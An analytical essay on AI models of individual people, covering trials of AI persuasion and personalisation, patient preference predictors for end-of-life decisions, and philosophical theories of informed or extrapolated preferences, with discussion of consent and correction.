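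The AI also had an advantage in persuading people to donate money. In another experiment, people talked to either an AI or a professional canvasser, then could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable.

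### What the 81% figure compares

A well-known trial, reported in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, seems to show that personal data matters far more. Participants debated political questions online with either another person or GPT-4, and some of these opponents received demographic facts about the participant. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds of higher agreement after the debate rose by 81.2%.

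An 81.2% rise in the odds means a smaller percentage rise in the chance. If someone has a 50% chance of moving towards their opponent's side after debating a human, the odds are 1 to 1. Raising the odds by 81.2%, to 1.812 to 1, increases the chance to about 64%.

The 81.2% figure also comes from comparing GPT-4 with personal data to human opponents without it. Both the kind of opponent and what the opponent knew differed, so the figure can't be the effect of the data alone. The experiments with debaters show how much the kind of opponent can matter. Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points, and the AI moved them by 8.2 points more, apparently without any personal data.

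Measuring the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it, and Salvi's trial was small for this purpose. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists 300 participants for the trial's comparison of people with personalised GPT-4 and 300 for its comparison of people with ordinary GPT-4. If changes of opinion on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing two groups of 300 gives a margin of error of about 3.2 points either way. A trial would then need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of 0.43 points. Salvi's result is therefore compatible with a personalisation effect as small as the one in the larger experiments, and also with a much bigger one.

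Other results are mixed. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies by Sandra Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT fitted to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than messages that weren't personalised. It also describes an experiment in which fitting political messages to their readers made GPT-4 little more persuasive on average. In the paper's own first experiment, people liked advertisements by an AI and by human experts about equally, but both sets were personalised, so the result doesn't show whether personalisation helped. Of the 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders that Hölbling and colleagues collected, only Salvi's involved personalisation.

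### True, false and hidden information

If personalisation works because the information is right, wrong information should make a message less persuasive. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested this with charity appeals. They sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each person saw six short social media posts, some by human writers and some by GPT-4.5, and could divide a bonus of ten cents between themselves and the charities. Some posts addressed the reader's own group, some no particular group, and some a group with the opposite traits. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man might see a post written for young, non-religious, left-wing women.

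In the first experiment (658 participants), falsely personalised posts did worse. In the second (642 participants), correctly personalised posts did better. This is evidence that even four facts about a person can matter when the message is short and the reader can't reply. But the false profiles were wrong about every fact, which is an unusually severe error. The profiles also divide all Americans into 24 groups, so millions of people share the same one.

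Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, used a very different sort of personal information, measurements of heart rate and pupil size. Each of the 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset and had four spoken conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. The chatbot received the person's measurements in two of the conversations, which participants learned only halfway through the session.

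Before they knew, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements, compared with 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole session, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them. But only the chatbot with the measurements was also instructed to work out the person's state and adapt its tone. It asked fewer questions too, so it may have been more persuasive because it sounded more certain. A follow-up could keep the instructions the same and sometimes give the chatbot another person's heart rate, to test whether the person's own measurements make it more persuasive.

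The largest commercial test involved about 330,000 customers of a bank. According to Market Business News' *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing*, researchers at the consultancy Oliver Wyman and Columbia Business School described it in a working paper in September 2026. The bank already had models for choosing which customers to contact. The new process also used digital twins, based on customers' accounts and spending, to help choose how to present each offer. With the new process, 6% more people took a credit card and 25% more moved their salary payments to the bank than with the bank's usual messages.

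These are relative increases. If 2% of customers would have accepted each offer anyway, the increases would raise the rates to 2.12% and 2.5%. The credit card result was only marginally significant. Customers in the new process also received more varied messages than other customers, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the twins. The new messages may have been better on average, whoever received them. Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs the first 12 authors, which is another reason for caution.

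### Why a weak model may add nothing

Knowing more about people helps a persuader only if different messages work on different people. Suppose a recruiter has one letter about salary and another about working from home. If the salary letter works better on every candidate, he should send it to everyone, and a perfect model of each candidate would not help him.

Now suppose there are two equally common types of candidate. The salary letter raises the first type's interest in the job by 12 points and the second type's by 8. The letter about home working raises the first type's interest by 6 points and the second type's by 10. If the recruiter sends everyone the salary letter, he gets an average of 10 points. If he uses a model to guess each candidate's type and sends the letter that suits it, the result depends on how often the model is right:

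| How often the model is right | Average increase in interest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 75% | 10 |
| 90% | 10.6 |
| 100% | 11 |

A model that is right 60% of the time does better than a coin toss, but the recruiter would do better still by sending everyone the salary letter. A model helps only if it is right more than 75% of the time. A trial of the weaker model would correctly find that it didn't help, but wouldn't show whether a more accurate one would. As the bottom row shows, even perfect knowledge adds only one point here, because the two types respond similarly to the salary letter.

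This helps in weighing two readings of the trials. The first is that persuasion depends mostly on general knowledge of people. The reward model that improved replies had learned from more than 56,000 earlier conversations which replies tend to change people's minds, and adding facts about the individual improved its choices by less than a point. In the experiments with debaters, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was significant in 45 of the 49 groups the researchers examined, which differed in demographics, politics and other traits. If people mostly respond to the same things, good arguments would help the recruiter more than a file on Ruth would.

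On the second reading, the trials haven't tested whether a complete model would give its owner great power, because none of the persuaders had anything close to one. Demographic facts barely improved Claude's predictions of people's survey answers in Park's study, so we shouldn't expect them to improve persuasion much either. A persuader with a profile also still has to guess which message will work, whereas one with a predictively complete model could predict it. The reward model came closer to such a model, since it predicted reactions to particular replies. But it chose among drafts that one AI had written using one strategy, and Hackenburg and colleagues think it would probably do better if it could choose between strategies.

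I think the first reading is right about persuasion as people practise it now. Anyone who wants to change many people's opinions a little would get more from spending money on a better AI and more arguments than on personal data. But that reading is a weaker guide to what could happen to one person. Ruth might change her mind if she learned that the firm has a flat with a spare room for her father. Hardly anyone else would care about this, so it would never appear in a message written for the average candidate, and its effect would hardly show in a trial that reported only averages.

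Defenders of the second reading, though, can explain away any disappointing trial by saying that the model of each person wasn't good enough. To make their claim testable, they have to predict that persuasion will get stronger as the models improve.

### An experiment that would test the claim

A suitable experiment would measure how accurate the model of each person is, and then check whether more accurate models make persuasion more effective. It could work as follows:

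1. Volunteers give a long interview, answer hundreds of survey questions, and report their reactions to 100 messages on various topics.
2. The researchers build a model of each volunteer. They decide at random how much of the volunteer's data to use, from almost none to all of it.
3. An AI writes 50 messages on a new topic, all of similar length and with a similar number of claims. Each model picks the message it predicts will work best on its volunteer.
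4. Each volunteer receives one message, chosen at random from three: the one their own model picked, the one another volunteer's model picked, and the one that works best on people in general.
5. The researchers measure the volunteer's opinion before the message, straight afterwards and several months later. They also offer a real choice, such as whether to donate some money.

Researchers need to randomly vary how much data a model has about each person, because people who are easy to predict may also be unusually easy or hard to persuade. If people with firm opinions are both predictable and hard to persuade, the most accurate models would seem the least useful for persuasion, even if greater accuracy made everyone easier to persuade.

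Using messages based on another volunteer's model avoids the problem in the bank trial, because both groups would receive equally varied messages from the same pool, but only one group's messages would fit their readers. Comparing messages based on a volunteer's own model with the best general message would answer the recruiter's question of whether a profile is worth having at all.

Accuracy is harder to measure here than in a survey, because nobody can show Ruth the salary letter, erase it from her memory and then show her the one about home working. The owner of an emulation could do this with a copy. The researchers would have to check the predictions on groups. They could find everyone for whom the models predict that one message will beat another by 5 points, and randomly choose which of the two each person receives. If the models are right, the two groups' average responses will differ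 by about 5 points.

If opinion changes again have a standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment would need about 6,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference. Testing each volunteer on several topics would reduce this number.

If persuasion hardly improved as the models became more accurate, that would support the first reading, while a steady improvement would support the second. If more accurate models made no difference up to some point and then began to help, as in the example of the two letters, the existing trials would have been misleading about better models. None of these results could show directly what a complete model would do. But if persuasion was still improving among the people who were modelled most accurately, we would have reason to expect better models to improve it further.

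*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) compares digital twins based on interviews with twins based on demographics alone, and notes that little is known about how well twins predict reactions to new advertisements. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) uses twins to predict how effective a particular person will find a message. Asking people to rate a message is easier than measuring whether it changed their minds, but it can't replace that measurement. In the headset study, people's ratings of the chatbot fell after they learned about the sensors, while their opinions moved towards its position about as much as before.

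## Uses that would serve the person

A model of Ruth could be more useful to Ruth than to the Bristol recruiter. Suppose a car accident leaves her unconscious, and her doctors want to know whether to keep her alive on a ventilator. She has left no instructions. Her father is sure she would want the treatment, but her sister is sure she wouldn't.

In many countries, when a patient can't make a decision, whoever decides for them is supposed to choose what they would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that this standard, known as substituted judgment, combines a factual question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. A model of the patient can help only with the factual question.

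### How often relatives are right

In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates, the people who decide for patients, know what patients want. Patients said what they would want in imaginary scenarios, and surrogates tried to predict their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the studies covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios, most of them about treatment needed to save or sustain life.

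*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that surrogates were right about patients' treatment wishes 68% of the time. They were no more accurate if the patient had chosen them or if the two had already discussed treatment. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had talked with the patient were considerably more accurate.

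### A predictor for one patient

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed an algorithm to help surrogates. It would use a large survey to find what people of Ruth's age, sex and background usually want, and predict that she wants the same. Critics objected that this ignores her own values and reasons.

In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) suggests training a language model further on material by or about the patient. For Ruth, this might include her emails, medical records, conversations with her doctor and answers to questions about treatment. Her family could also answer questions about her. Engineers could give the medical material more weight by training the model on it more times than on, say, her shopping history.

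The predictor would estimate which treatment Ruth would want, and how strongly. It would also estimate how she would want others to make the decision, including how much say to give her father.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) is the closest thing to a test so far. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Its models were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the participants' partners. But even a model that used only demographic facts beat the partners, so the result is weak evidence for personalisation. The accuracy would also be less impressive if about 70% of the participants gave the same answer, because a doctor could then do as well by assuming that answer for everyone.

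A team in Singapore is building a predictor closer to the original proposal. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. Agreement is good evidence only if people choose before they see the system's suggestion, since they may otherwise go along with it.

Language models don't always learn from a person's choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave several models 20 examples of one person's decisions about which patient should get a kidney, then asked them to predict that person's other decisions. The examples helped little or not at all. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions was right 82% of the time when people had to choose and 76% when they could be undecided, so the examples contained information that the language models failed to use.

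*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to the authors' critics, cites the 85% result from the early version of Park's study and says that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But that figure is accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. On the same measure, the surrogates' 68% would also be 85% if patients repeated their own answers 80% of the time (68 ÷ 80).

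### How much error doctors could accept

A predictor for Ruth's doctors needs to be right about only a few kinds of treatment, rather than every situation she could meet, and it needs to give a probability that the doctors can trust.

Suppose that letting Ruth die when she would have wanted treatment is four times as bad as treating her when she wouldn't have. The doctors should then treat her unless the probability that she would want it is below 0.2. If the predictor's estimate is 0.3, they should keep her on the ventilator, even though she would probably refuse. If the predictor gave only the more likely answer, that she would refuse, the doctors would make the wrong decision.

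These probabilities are hard to check because an unconscious patient can't say whether the prediction was right. Even if Ruth recovers, the accident may have changed her views. Researchers therefore have to test predictors the way they test surrogates, against healthy people's answers about imaginary situations, and people may choose differently when the situation is real.

### Why a prediction is not a decision

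Even if a neighbour could predict with certainty how Ruth will vote, he would have no right to fill in her ballot. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, make a similar objection to the personalised predictor. They argue that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding her reasons, and that only another autonomous person can fully understand them. Both later helped develop the Swiss predictor, so they see some value in prediction.

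Earp and colleagues reply that this holds a machine to a higher standard than a relative. If Ruth's sister correctly reports what Ruth told her last month, nobody complains that she doesn't fully understand Ruth's reasons. This comparison is less helpful than it looks, because the sister is passing on a decision that Ruth made. A predictor is more like a sister who never discussed the subject with Ruth and makes an informed guess. But doctors already rely on such guesses, and the vote differs from Ruth's medical case because she can vote for herself, whereas someone else has to decide about the ventilator.

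Starke and Jox also doubt that control would remain with relatives, who might feel unable to overrule a predictor with a better record than their own. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it.

Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. Ruth could say in advance whose judgement should count if the predictor and her family disagree.

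### Evidence the predictor might add nothing to

A language model can imitate Ruth's style without accurately predicting what she wants. If her emails never touch on illness or dying, it may express the views most common in its original training data, using her favourite phrases. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that the predictor has to rely on guesses from other people when a patient's records don't show what she wants, and that when they do, her family would learn more by reading them. A remark about never wanting to live on a machine means something different in a letter to a sick friend than in a joke after a bad film, and training the model on it removes that context.

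Marchegiani would rather have an AI that searches Ruth's records and shows her family the relevant passages, with dates and sources. This seems safer, but the dilemma leaves out evidence that is too scattered for a person to piece together. Suppose Ruth's messages contain 20 independent hints, each of which multiplies the odds that she would refuse treatment by 1.1. No single hint would convince her sister, but together they turn even odds into about 6.7 to 1, or a probability of 87%. A good predictor could combine such hints, and the search could then show the family which passages mattered most.

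### Choices the patient would disown

Ruth might have refused a life-saving injection because she was terrified of needles. A predictor that had learned this could correctly forecast her refusal, but few people would think the doctors should let her die to avoid using a needle.

Earp and colleagues agree, and now say that the predictor should look for the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even where she would have chosen something else because of fear or weakness of will. This makes the proposal more attractive but harder to test. If the predictor recommends treatment and Ruth had always said "no needles", an engineer can't tell from her behaviour alone whether the prediction is wrong or correctly discounts a phobia. He has to judge which of her choices were mistakes. So the predictor now needs some interpretive completeness as well as accurate forecasts.

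Ruth could review the predictor's answers while she is well. Some ethicists suggest that it could draft a living will for her to correct and sign. If it wrote "no injections", she could explain that she hates needles but would want the doctors to ignore this in an emergency. Her signature would also partly answer Starke and Jox, because the doctors would then be following instructions she had approved.

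### What a better-informed Ruth would want

People who are awake and healthy can also want the wrong thing. A thirsty man may reach for a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. According to full-information accounts, what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Part of the appeal, as *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) explains, is that these accounts tie a person's good to their own motivations, so it can't be something the person wouldn't care about.

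Richard Brandt proposed one version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He would have Ruth bring the available facts to mind, vividly and repeatedly, and see which of her desires remained. If she dislikes Bristol because of one wet weekend there when she was nine, the dislike might fade as she thought about what the city is like.

Peter Railton noticed that a fully informed person can have different needs from an ordinary one. Someone who knows everything has no wish to look up when a film starts, though Ruth may need to. In 1986 he therefore defined a person's good as what they would want their actual self to want if they were "fully and vividly informed" and made no errors of reasoning. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual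 self to want clear fluids.

This works well for Lonnie because he and his adviser both want him to feel better. Ruth's choice may be harder to settle with facts. She might have to compare caring for her father in Leeds with running a department in Bristol, and perhaps with options she has never considered, such as joining a convent.

### Whether one adviser could know every life

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that such accounts are unworkable because some lives can't be judged by anyone who hasn't lived them, and living one life can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. For example, someone who has spent thirty years in a convent may no longer be able to experience ambition as an ambitious person does.

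Sobel thinks the best hope for the full-information account is an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and regains all the memories at the end. But remembering a quiet life after several exciting ones may be very different from living it. Regaining so many memories might drive the adviser mad, or she might find Ruth's actual life so poor by comparison that she thinks Ruth would be better off dead. There is also more than one possible adviser, since the fully informed Ruth of thirty might disagree with the fully informed Ruth of sixty.

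Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person needs particular concerns and a particular temperament to appreciate certain lives, and that nobody could have all of these at once. She also asked why Ruth should obey such an adviser, who starts from Ruth's present motives, when Ruth may wish she were a different kind of person. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), Beaulieu replies that Ruth's ideals are among her motives, so the adviser would take them into account.

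These objections are most damaging to the claim that a fully informed adviser defines what is good for Ruth, because a definition has to work in every case. An adviser who only aims to be useful could compare the two jobs Ruth is considering and leave out the convent. But if Sobel is right that some lives can be judged only from the inside, even this adviser may need some experiential completeness, because she would have to know what Ruth's homesickness would be like and how much it would hurt.

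### Experiences that change the judge

L. A. Paul raised a related problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Having a first child is her main real-life example. In an imaginary one, people can choose to become vampires, and everyone who has done it says they are glad.

Suppose Ruth is wondering whether to have a child, and a perfect model tells her how she would rate each life:

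| Ruth's choice | Rating by her present values | Rating by the values she would have as a mother |
|---|---|---|
| Have a child | 4 | 9 |
| Have no child | 7 | 3 |

Whichever Ruth chooses, she will be glad afterwards. Even if all four of the model's numbers were right, they wouldn't settle what she should do, because the model can't determine which column she should use. Paul suggests that Ruth instead ask whether she wants to discover what becoming a mother would be like and who she would become.

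Ruth can't simply trust the judgment of the person she would be afterwards. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky notes that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but that this gives nobody a reason to supply him with it. Most people would treat motherhood differently, but to explain why, they would have to say which changes in a person's values are improvements. A more detailed model of Ruth wouldn't settle that.

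### Extrapolating what people want

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". He wanted the AI to follow the wishes on which people would converge, because its programmers might get a list of values wrong.

crazy88, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, and a co-author point out that the AI might first have to do this for each individual. In his comment, Yudkowsky explains how it could work for the man with the bleach. The AI builds a model that accurately predicts what the man will do, which is to drink. It then separates his values from his beliefs, replaces his beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The new model chooses water.

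Accurate predictions aren't enough for the second step. The two interpretations of Karl predicted all the same choices between tickets, but on the first he valued the prize equally in any weather, and on the second he valued it twice as much in the rain. Suppose the AI knows that the real probability of rain is 0.25, and is choosing for him between the rain ticket and a ticket with a 0.35 chance of the prize in any weather. On the first interpretation, the rain ticket is worth 0.25 and the other is worth 0.35, so the AI would choose the other ticket. On the second, the rain ticket is worth 2 × 0.25, or 0.5, and the other is worth 0.35 × 1.25, or about 0.44, so it would choose the rain ticket. To extrapolate what someone wants in this way, the AI needs interpretive completeness, or something close to it.

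The LessWrong article suggests dealing with Sobel's many advisers by simulating versions of a person who have developed in different ways and letting them vote and bargain, so that no single version would have to live every life. But one reader asked why such a parliament should settle disagreements within a person when few people think voting settles what is good for a society. Yudkowsky also warns that the models should be abstract, because a detailed simulation might itself be a person.

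The AI researcher Paul Christiano took a different approach in 2012. He tried to define mathematically a procedure that identifies the right goals for an AI, so that the AI could be given the procedure instead of the goals themselves. Bostrom calls this "indirect normativity". Christiano's procedure starts with detailed data about one person's brain, and uses the simplest programs that reproduce the data as a model of that person. Christiano then imagines giving the modelled person unlimited time and computing power to think about what the AI should do. The AI's goal is whatever the person finally writes down. The AI doesn't have to run this process, because it can reason about the likely result, much as a mathematician can show that an enormous number is even without writing it out.

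Christiano's procedure doesn't require anyone to separate the person's values from their beliefs, because the modelled person does the thinking. But the model has to be right about situations no one has ever been in, which probably requires causal completeness. A program could match every recording of someone's brain and still behave quite unlike them after a thousand years of reflection. If each year carried an independent 1% chance of a serious departure from how the real person would think, the chance of a century without one would be about 37%.

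The amount of error that is tolerable depends on who can correct it. If an adviser's model predicts that Ruth would enjoy Bristol, she can disagree, visit the city or come home after six months. An AI that extrapolated humanity's wishes once and then acted on them might leave nobody able to reverse a mistake.

### Who may build, correct and delete a model

Earp and colleagues think using a predictor should be voluntary wherever possible. Ruth could choose which records it may use and exclude old social media posts that no longer reflect her views. A hospital could run the model on its own computers so no outside company received her data. If she had lost consciousness before anyone asked her, her family might consent for her, or the hospital might use only public information or do without the predictor. Earp and colleagues take no position on which of these is best.

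Ruth's consent doesn't cover everyone in her records. Her emails include what her father told her about his health, and he may not want a hospital to train a model on it. Her consent to one use also doesn't imply consent to another. If doctors can use the model to predict which treatments she would refuse, a recruiter could use it to work out what job offer she would accept, so whoever holds it should have to use it only for the purpose she agreed to.

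It also matters whether the model's holder gains from a particular answer. Some surrogates in the interviews feared that hospitals might use predictors to deny patients expensive care, or that the predictors would be biased against minority groups. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of long-standing mistrust of doctors. A model trained on past orders could mistake that mistrust for a wish to have every possible treatment.

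Correcting a model is easier in some designs than in others. If Ruth finds an embarrassing or misleading message in a searchable archive, she can remove it. If a language model has already learned from the message, the effect is spread through the model's parameters, and her engineers may have to train it again without the message. Ruth may also want to correct things that are true. If the model predicts that she would put her career before her father, and she insists that she wouldn't, a doctor who wants to follow her considered wishes should probably accept the correction, but a researcher forecasting what she will do should be more careful about accepting it.

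A predictor that is only a set of records and statistics should be simple to delete, and Ruth could require the hospital to erase it when she recovers or dies. But deleting an emulation of her brain might be killing someone, if the emulation had a mind.

Refusing to build such models also has drawbacks. If surrogates are right 68% of the time, a predictor that was right 72% of the time would prevent 40 errors in every 1,000 predictions, including some about whether a person lives or dies. It might also spare relatives some of the distress of deciding alone. Patients with no relatives could gain the most, because there may be nobody now who can say what they would have wanted. Ruth's father and sister already have mental models of her, which she can't inspect.
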